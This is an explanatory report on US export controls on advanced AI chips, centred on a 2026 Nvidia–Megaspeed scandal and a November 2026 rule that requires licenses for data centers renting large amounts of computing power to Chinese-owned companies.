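# Gulf loopholes in US AI chip export rules after the 2026 Nvidia scandal

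## How do US export controls on AI chips work?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, mainly to keep China from getting them. The restrictions covered very little renting of chips until November 2026. That month, days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, the Commerce Department extended them to some cases in which a Chinese company rents such chips in a data center abroad. In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Dent (2026), a senior fellow at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, called this a major step forward but argued that the Gulf states remain a weak point, because advanced American chips are now arriving there in data centers whose operators "maintain extensive ties with China".

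### Exports, licenses and triggers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment of the same item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, such as when one company in Riyadh hands a server to another company there.

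The rules also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain items that foreign factories make with American technology. Without this rule, the controls would not cover many of the chips they are meant to restrict, because Nvidia designs its chips but has foundries such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co (TSMC) make them.

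The sender must determine whether a transaction needs an export license, which is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a given country or company, or for a given use. The sender is the exporter when an item ships from the United States, but can be a foreign reseller or data center operator in a reexport or transfer. BIS can still approve a transaction that needs a license. It reviews applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review, and it exempts some kinds of transaction from the license requirement.

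A requirement can attach to a shipment in different ways:

- **By destination.** Since 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any customer in 45 countries, among them China and most of the Middle East.
- **By buyer.** A company with its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) has its headquarters there, needs a licensed seller even if the company itself operates in Malaysia.
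- **By use.** An end-use control applies when the item will serve a particular purpose, such as a missile program, whatever country it goes to.

End-use controls generally depend on what the exporter knows. The EAR defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot avoid liability by declining to ask obvious questions. Destination controls are stricter, because an exporter who ships without a required license breaks the rule regardless of what the exporter knew.

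BIS sorts countries into Country Groups, which determine how strictly it treats exports to them. Group A:5 contains close partners. Group D:4 contains countries under certain restrictions, including limits on help with missiles, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is in D:5. The chip rules name Macau separately. A country's place on these lists can change. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates' place changed in July 2026, when Washington eased controls on Nvidia chips and military equipment.

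### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS uses a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP). The formula belongs to the technical notes of control-list entry 3A090, which BIS revised in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The factor of 2 is used because engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is how many bits represent each number. The score is multiplied by bit length, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

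Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can perform up to about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 rule's threshold of 4,800 for the most tightly controlled class of chips. BIS can also add up the TPP of all the chips a customer uses, which lets it set limits for whole data centers as well as single chips.

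### Owning a chip and renting one

Chinese companies have two broad ways around a ban on direct sales. One is diversion, in which someone moves the chips to a user or country that the rules do not allow, usually through an intermediary. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, mapped active routes by which restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, including transshipment through Southeast Asia. The other is remote access. For example, a developer in Shanghai could rent a few thousand processors in a Malaysian data center, upload its data over the internet, train a model and download the result while the chips stay in Malaysia.

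Diverting chips was always illegal, but renting access to them generally was not, because of a letter BIS wrote in January 2009. A company had asked whether the EAR covered grid and cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

The provider was therefore not the exporter when a customer sent the results of a computation abroad, and it did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria were not allowed to use computers shipped under one license exception, but BIS decided that this ban could not sensibly apply in a cloud where nobody can tell which machine a user is on.

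BIS left some limits in place. A provider that sent controlled software or nonpublic technical instructions to a customer was exporting them. An American who knew that a service would directly assist a missile program in a D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, needed a license even if no goods moved.

The second letter that lawyers usually cite, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), was about software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS repeated its 2009 position and concluded that no software had left the country. DeButts (2014) counts this as the agency's third opinion on cloud services, but it did not revisit the renting of processors. The legal basis for renting out AI chips was therefore still the 2009 letter, a four-page answer to one company about customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs". BIS had warned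 in that letter that different facts might bring different obligations.

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from serving remote customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. The industry relied on this gap. However, a BIS policy statement, discussed in the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), said that a company may need a license to export chips if it knows that a cloud provider will use them to train AI for Chinese customers. American individuals and companies that support such training may need one too.

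How far BIS could go beyond this was uncertain, because its mandate from Congress covers items but barely covers services. On January 12, 2026, the House passed a bill to give BIS express power over remote access, but it had not become law when Gibson Dunn wrote. Lawyers also disagree about the legal status of earlier data center deployments with remote Chinese users. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes BIS's claims on this point in the November 2026 rule as "significant but contestable".

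### From October 2022 to the summer of 2026

Controls on the chips themselves developed faster. On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and their use in supercomputers. In October 2023, it extended the license requirement to the 45 countries. From November 17, 2023, the requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, so a firm barred from buying chips in Shenzhen could not order them through a subsidiary in another country.

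In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions by country. Morrison Foerster describes the scheme in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Eighteen partners, including Australia and the United Kingdom, faced effectively no restrictions. China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under tight controls. Every other country, including the UAE, fell in between, and licensing decisions for this group depended on how much computing power the buyer wanted and what security it promised.

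Each buyer in this middle tier could get up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license. The White House estimated this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip, the score of an H100. Data center operators that passed a security review could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips through 2027.

None of it took effect in practice, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. This gave Gulf buyers limited relief. Under older Biden-era rules, every chip sale to Saudi Arabia or the UAE still needed US approval, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* recounts, and approvals came slowly.

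BIS meanwhile relaxed one control on China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, the agency would consider some chip exports to China case by case. Eligible chips were subject to a TPP ceiling of 21,000 and a limit on memory bandwidth, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H100 is well below the TPP ceiling. Applicants also had to list remote users in certain countries, an early attempt to regulate chip rental through hardware sales. Gibson Dunn thought BIS came close to the limit of its authority by making exports depend on vetting the users of a downstream service.

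### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it removed the 2023 requirement on Chinese companies abroad from section 744.23 of the EAR and, for the most powerful chips, merged it into the new worldwide requirement in section 742.6. BIS then told its officials not to enforce the worldwide requirement. This made it unclear whether the older restriction on Chinese subsidiaries was still in force, a side effect that few people noticed for a year.

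"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated May 29, 2026, argued that it had, and circulated quickly in Washington. On Sunday, May 31, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance said that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company is located. BIS added that the requirement dated from November 2023 and that it had been enforcing it all along. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered products containing the chips, which mattered because most buyers get their chips already built into servers.

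In *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins reported that some Trump officials and export control practitioners disagreed with this history and believed no license had been necessary until that Sunday. On their reading, server makers could lawfully have sold Nvidia-based servers to Alibaba in most countries outside China. A BIS official told Hawkins that the gap had never existed and that any such sale would have been a violation.

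Nvidia sided with BIS on how the rule worked in practice, saying that its partners had always acted as if the requirement applied. It said its own direct sales were never in question because the Commerce Department had separately required it, by letter, to obtain licenses. Some firms did keep applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

BIS has a fair case on the text alone. It did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, and suspending enforcement of a rule does not repeal it. But an exporter reading the May 2025 announcement could not have known that BIS meant to keep enforcing one part of a provision it had just disowned.

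The guidance also went beyond restating the 2023 rule. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), pointed out that the old provision applied only to sellers who knew their customer was Chinese-owned, while the one BIS now relies on carries strict liability. BIS also allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using chips they already had. That allowance fits a little awkwardly with BIS's claim that the law was clear throughout, though BIS may only have wanted to avoid shutting down working data centers.

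The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime is unknown. One chip industry source put it in the hundreds of thousands, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), but a single unnamed source is weak evidence for so large a number. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought purchases had "very likely" been "at scale". Hawkins could not establish that any such sale had taken place.

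McGuire also warned that TSMC and other foundries might no longer have to do extra checks to make sure their chips are not for Chinese front companies, a second possible gap that the guidance did not address. BIS also denies that this gap exists. In an earlier case, from 2024, TSMC had made millions of processors for a company that passed them to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

The dispute mattered less for the Gulf than for Malaysia or Singapore, because Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the countries where every buyer of advanced chips, Chinese or not, had needed a license since 2023. The guidance dealt only with chip shipments to Chinese companies, so in the summer of 2026 a Chinese firm could still generally rent time on chips already in a Gulf data center under the reasoning of the 2009 letter.

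## Did the Nvidia scandal cause the new rules?

The scandal probably hastened the November 2026 rule, but the rule did not originate with it. BIS released the rule on Sunday, November 15, three days after Huang resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. By then officials had been arguing for months about Chinese access to such chips abroad, and the Commerce Department had already drafted and shelved restrictions that partly overlapped with the rule.

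### Megaspeed's business

Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, put them in data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS's 2009 letter generally allowed such rentals, but Megaspeed's accusers suspect it of sending the chips themselves to China without a license.

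The company's total assets reached nearly US$3 billion in 2024, roughly 90 times the figure for late 2023, according to Singapore corporate filings reported by the Associated Press in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Revenue rose from zero in 2023 to more than US$294 million in 2024, about a tenth of the assets. A company still installing its hardware would show a similar ratio, so the low revenue is not a sign that chips went missing.

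C4ADS put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at US$4.6 billion. Bloomberg and The New York Times have described the company as Southeast Asia's largest importer of that hardware. C4ADS also traced a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed licenses if its ultimate parent was Chinese, but the owners' possible ties are far from proof that it was.

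### From the first reports to the resignation

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former top executive at Megaspeed. The two are not related. The Times said the agencies had concluded that she was passing information directly to Beijing. On November 8, President Trump announced that the FBI was investigating. Three days later, the Times reported that Jensen Huang had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who reported to him.

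Huang resigned on Thursday, November 12. The same day, Megaspeed issued its first statement on the scandal, saying that it took US export control law "extremely seriously" and had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. On Friday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to act against Megaspeed sooner. BIS released the rule that Sunday, and by Monday commentators were treating it as a result of the scandal. In *Nvidia*, a column for National Review, Stuttaford (2026) counted the rule among the scandal's "repercussions" but also called it overdue.

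### The reinstatement and the hearing

On November 17, Nvidia's board was still saying that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but on November 23 it voted unanimously to reinstate him. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) quotes the board as saying that, after input from "senior levels" of the US government, it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the board and "convinced them", and that the fall in Nvidia's share price had made this easier. The shares rose more than 30% that day.

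Also on November 23, Commerce moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies and individuals, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand went on the list with it. Exporters now need a license to send these seven companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse license applications.

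House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2. On December 3, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee and conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He and Nvidia had denied this for years. He said the smuggling was happening far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer" (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

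Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang replied that the people renting were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem", according to Newsweek's account of the session, *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He also described a new Nvidia technology called Fleet Intelligence, which helps detect where chips are, but conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it.

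### What is established, alleged and denied

Huang acknowledged the relationship at the hearing and said he had told neither Nvidia's board nor the government about it.

Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence are only alleged, and some accounts make stronger claims than others. The Times reported a finding that she was passing information to Beijing. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) attributes a weaker claim to US officials, that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. China's government called the allegations "purely unsubstantiated", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. Jensen Huang does not believe she is a Chinese asset and denies giving her sensitive information about Nvidia. He also said the US government never gave him a defensive intelligence briefing about her, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways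 from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His opinion is weak evidence about her ties, because he seems not to have seen what the agencies had.

Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips is also unresolved. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of it but was still investigating the company and its affiliates, some of which Nvidia had learned about only from news reports. He said Nvidia had earlier tried to check its chips at Megaspeed's data centers, where computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and had come to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Huang learned of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, at least five months before Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025.

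Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had exported chips to China, and it told NPR in November 2026 that its business was lawful and that Alice Huang had left in 2025. The Entity List rule does not directly contradict the company's denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion without asserting that any took place.

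The criminal investigation is still open. Commerce began examining Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026). It later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026), and Justice now leads the case. In a joint statement with Commerce on November 17, the Department of Justice (2026) said it was breaking its usual silence on open investigations to correct "inaccurate information". Singapore is also investigating. As of November 11, EconoTimes had found no reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed.

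On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement did not cover Megaspeed, and it came before the investigation had finished. Huang said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. His assurance was limited to what Nvidia believed, but the EAR defines knowledge broadly enough that a seller can be liable without holding that belief.

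### The fight over who should act

The policy dispute began well before the scandal. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark results came close to those of the newest Anthropic and OpenAI systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips, and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

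A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies use Nvidia hardware abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report of August 7. The staff were making one list of countries with black markets that sent restricted chips to China and another of countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office because remote access was not then illegal.

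The review shows that BIS was studying the problem before anyone had reported on Huang's private life, but not that it was about to regulate. Commerce had by then shelved several draft rules, including one that would have limited chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears of diversion. Commerce also had a legal reason to hesitate, because there were doubts about BIS's authority over remote access.

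Bessent offered a less charitable explanation on CNBC on November 13. He said Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but Commerce "has the pen". He said he was frustrated because Trump had made it clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips "above H100s". That account of Trump's position does not fit the record very well, since in January Trump had approved sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory.

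In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, Catalini and Rugaber (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke. They also cited a Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reportedly close to Huang, had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to their request for comment.

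Two days later, the dispute surfaced in a BIS press release. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said that Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had both ordered the rule and drafted it. BIS normally drafts chip rules itself and sends them to other agencies for comment.

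Chris McGuire, now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented. He read the press release as showing that "Commerce resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end" until the White House forced it to. The wording is good evidence that Commerce did not lead the drafting, but weaker evidence of how hard it fought. If Commerce doubted its legal authority, it might have wanted the real drafters on record. The White House, in the middle of a scandal, might also have wanted to show that Lutnick's department had not been in charge.

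The White House denied that its policy had changed. Its spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek in December that the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips from "Chinese shell companies". That claim is hard to reconcile with the treasury secretary's complaint three weeks earlier.

The joint statement of November 17 gives Commerce a partial defense on Megaspeed, since it shows that the department had been examining the company since 2024. The Justice Department's request for a pause might also explain some of the delay in blacklisting it. But Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23, while the criminal investigation was still under way, so an open case evidently didn't prevent this. The investigation also wouldn't explain why Commerce had shelved broader restrictions on other companies.

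### Why "hastened" fits better than "created"

The rule's content suggests that much of the thinking behind it predates the scandal. It covers data centers anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power, adds license requirements for five countries, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC. Officials are unlikely to have devised all of this from scratch in the 17 days after the first Times report. The five countries include Malaysia and Thailand, the subjects of one of Commerce's shelved drafts. They also include Brazil, though it is far from Megaspeed's data centers and none of the seven blacklisted companies is based there.

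The rule's timing and authorship suggest that the scandal is why it came out in November. Commerce had held back its own drafts, but Treasury and the National Security Council overrode it within days of Huang's resignation. Huang had also been an effective lobbyist for looser controls, and he was out of office for those few days. This evidence is circumstantial, because no public document records when Treasury began drafting or why the White House chose that weekend. If the text was already finished in October, the scandal may have moved the date by only a few weeks. But if Commerce could otherwise have kept blocking it, there might have been no rule in 2026 without the scandal.

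The case for a direct effect is stronger for the Entity List decision. According to Bessent, four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a control list for months. Commerce acted ten days after he said so on television. A committee that includes State, Defense and Energy formally makes such decisions, so "the pen" presumably meant Commerce's control over when to bring a case forward and publish the result.

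The scandal also drew attention to Southeast Asia. In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were using American chips remotely. The five countries in the rule are these three, Indonesia and Brazil, none of which is a Gulf state.

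## What does the November 2026 rule require?

The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center in any country if that data center supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires a license for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, makes it harder for chip factories to show that a product falls outside the controls, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, when it appeared in the Federal Register.

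BIS issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, so it binds companies at once, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS said in its press release that the rule aims to bring remote access into line with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of American technology. The rule's background section names the uses that worry the government, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and it covers running AI models as well as training them.

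### The control on data centers

The rule adds an end-use control, Section 744.24, to the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center anywhere that gives certain customers "direct or indirect access" to a "significant volume of computing power." These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

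Renting out computing power is still not an export. BIS took that position in its 2009 letter, and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows it considerably but does not overturn it. BIS still regulates transactions in chips, but whether a transaction needs a license can now depend on the data center's customers.

Suppose a server maker sells 1,000 H100s to a Norwegian operator that has already agreed to rent 800 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The server maker needs a license if it knows about the agreement, because 800 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million. If the agreement is for 500 chips, or 7.9 million TPP, § 744.24 does not apply. If the operator makes the agreement for 800 chips a year after delivery, the server maker has not violated the rule, but the operator needs a license before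 giving the developer access to them.

The control covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the control list, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in entry 4A090. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers certain products that contain such chips but appear elsewhere on the list, and related software and technology.

The phrase "direct or indirect" seems meant to cover intermediaries. If an operator rents its chips to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller rents them to a Chinese developer, the operator is giving the developer indirect access. BIS also refers to access "to or for" a company, which might cover an operator that runs jobs for a Chinese client without letting the client log in.

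BIS will review license applications case by case. On paper, this is more lenient than its policy on sales. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy on exporting some chips to China but kept a presumption of denial for the same chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Unless BIS has since changed that policy, Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia has a better chance of getting approval to rent a large cluster than to buy one.

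### Knowledge and due diligence

The license requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. The EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a server maker could hardly claim ignorance if a data center's only announced tenant was a Chinese AI company. It would have a better defense if the operator had dozens of tenants and the Chinese one rented through a reseller.

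To limit such defenses, BIS requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A provider with large foreign customers now has to find out who owns them, whereas under the 2009 letter it did not even have to ask their nationality.

The required checks cover more than the license requirement does. If an investor in Beijing owns 30% of a Singapore startup, the provider should discover that, but the stake alone does not make the investor the startup's ultimate parent. If the startup also has its headquarters in Singapore, it is probably not a covered customer, even if its founders and engineers are Chinese. The stake would still give the provider reason to ask whether the startup is renting chips for someone else.

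Sellers several steps removed from the user will find these checks difficult, as Jensen Huang's Senate testimony suggests. The rule gives operators most of the work, which makes sense because they sign the rental contracts. But an operator in a third country has less reason than Nvidia to fear BIS once it has all the chips it needs.

### How many chips reach the threshold?

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of one chip. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3, so a provider crosses the threshold with its 759th H100. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the 95th server takes the provider over the limit.

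Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much faster. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,125 trillion multiply-accumulate operations. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 1,125 × 16 = 36,000. Dividing 12,000,000 by 36,000 gives 333.3, so 334 chips exceed the threshold.

These figures are for "dense" calculations, as the TPP formula requires. Nvidia often advertises a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a model. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the formula takes the highest score. This matters for the GB300, a later Blackwell product that is especially fast with 4-bit numbers.

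| Chip | Multiply-accumulate operations (trillions per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 494.5 | 16 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 1,125 | 16 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200, per chip in a 72-chip rack | 1,250 | 16 | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300, per chip in a 72-chip rack | 7,500 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

A provider could therefore give Chinese customers at most four full racks of GB200s, or two of GB300s, without a license under § 744.24.

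More chips can stay under the threshold if they are older and weaker. The most tightly controlled class of chips begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of computing power into a small area, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. It would take 2,501 chips with a TPP of 4,800, or 7,501 chips with a TPP of 1,600, to exceed the threshold.

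Twelve million TPP is less than half of the 26.9 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer in a middle-tier country obtain every year without a license. It is still enough to train a capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, which matches the H100's speed in AI calculations but has slower connections between chips. A customer with 758 H100s could use that much chip time in about five months. V3 was one of the best openly available models when it was released, though it is far behind the leading models of late 2026.

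TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can use it. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year does not trigger § 744.24, but one that rents 800 for a week does, although the first gets about 45 times as much total computing.

### Counting across sites and customers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and the rule applies. Without those links, each site would be counted separately at about 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

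Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count the sites together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 and Macau customers from the rest. The firm also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

The rule is harder to apply to unrelated operators. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of four companies in different countries, and each company might reasonably believe it was below the limit. The developer could not easily use all 2,800 for one training run, because chips in a large run exchange data constantly and long-distance connections are slow. It could still divide up work that needs less communication, such as running finished models or testing many small ones. If the developer connected the four clusters, they might count as linked, but the operators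 would need a license only if they knew about the connection.

It is also unclear whether computing power is added up across customers. The rule's summary refers to supplying computing power to "companies", while its background section refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster uses the plural and Wiley the singular. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, they have about 15.8 million TPP together, but none has more than 1.6 million. The operator cannot be sure that BIS will count each customer separately.

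### Chips already in data centers

The rule can also apply to chips that exporters shipped before it existed or before a Chinese customer appeared. Under the EAR, a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country can be an in-country transfer. The rule treats it as one when a data center starts providing more than 12 million TPP to covered companies after the chips arrive. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

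This fits less well when a data center was already serving Chinese customers before the rule came out, because its use of the chips has not changed. BIS wrote a separate provision for this case, § 744.24(b)(3). To continue serving those customers, the data center must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, or by February 17, 2027. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions".

That is a vaguer threat than a fine or prosecution. It should worry an operator that needs a steady supply of new chips or American spare parts, but one content with its existing hardware has less to lose. BIS may have chosen this penalty because it has questionable authority over a service that began lawfully and uses chips that are not being moved.

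The provision requires operators to have a license, not just a pending application, by the deadline, which falls 29 days after the comment period ends. They will therefore have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or the way it counts linked sites.

The 90 days apply only to existing services. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day "savings clause" for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. The clause lets qualifying shipments arrive under the old rules.

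### Chips inside foreign-made products

Under the EAR's *de minimis* exemption, a foreign-made product usually falls outside the regulations if controlled US parts make up no more than 25% of its value. Section 744.24 removes this exemption when a foreign manufacturer puts a covered American chip into a larger system and someone in the supply chain knows that the system will serve a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

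Few AI servers would have qualified for the exemption anyway, because AI chips account for so much of their price. The provision matters more for larger products, such as a prefabricated data center that includes its own power and cooling equipment.

BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule for chips made abroad. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing while repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that scope, § 744.24 might not have applied to some chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

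### The exemption for recommender systems

Data centers do not need a license under § 744.24 to provide computing power for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online store displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could be important to Chinese internet companies with many users abroad, because they need computing power close to those users.

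The same chips can run a recommender system and later train a language model. An operator may be able to see how heavily a customer is using the chips, but not for what purpose, especially if the customer encrypts its data. Recommender systems are also increasingly similar in design to language models, which makes the two harder to distinguish from outside. Operators will probably have to rely on contracts and customers' written assurances, and some customers will have an incentive to describe their work as recommendation.

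Morrison Foerster separately raises the issue of how this exemption relates to the 90-day deadline. In its background section, BIS states the deadline for existing providers and then adds that the license requirement will "not apply" to commercial recommender systems. The natural reading is that a data center providing only this service can ignore the deadline.

### The five countries

Under the second main part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS describes the risk of diversion in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply to this requirement, so sending even one server can require a license. The requirement applies whether or not the exporter suspects that the chips will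 end up in China.

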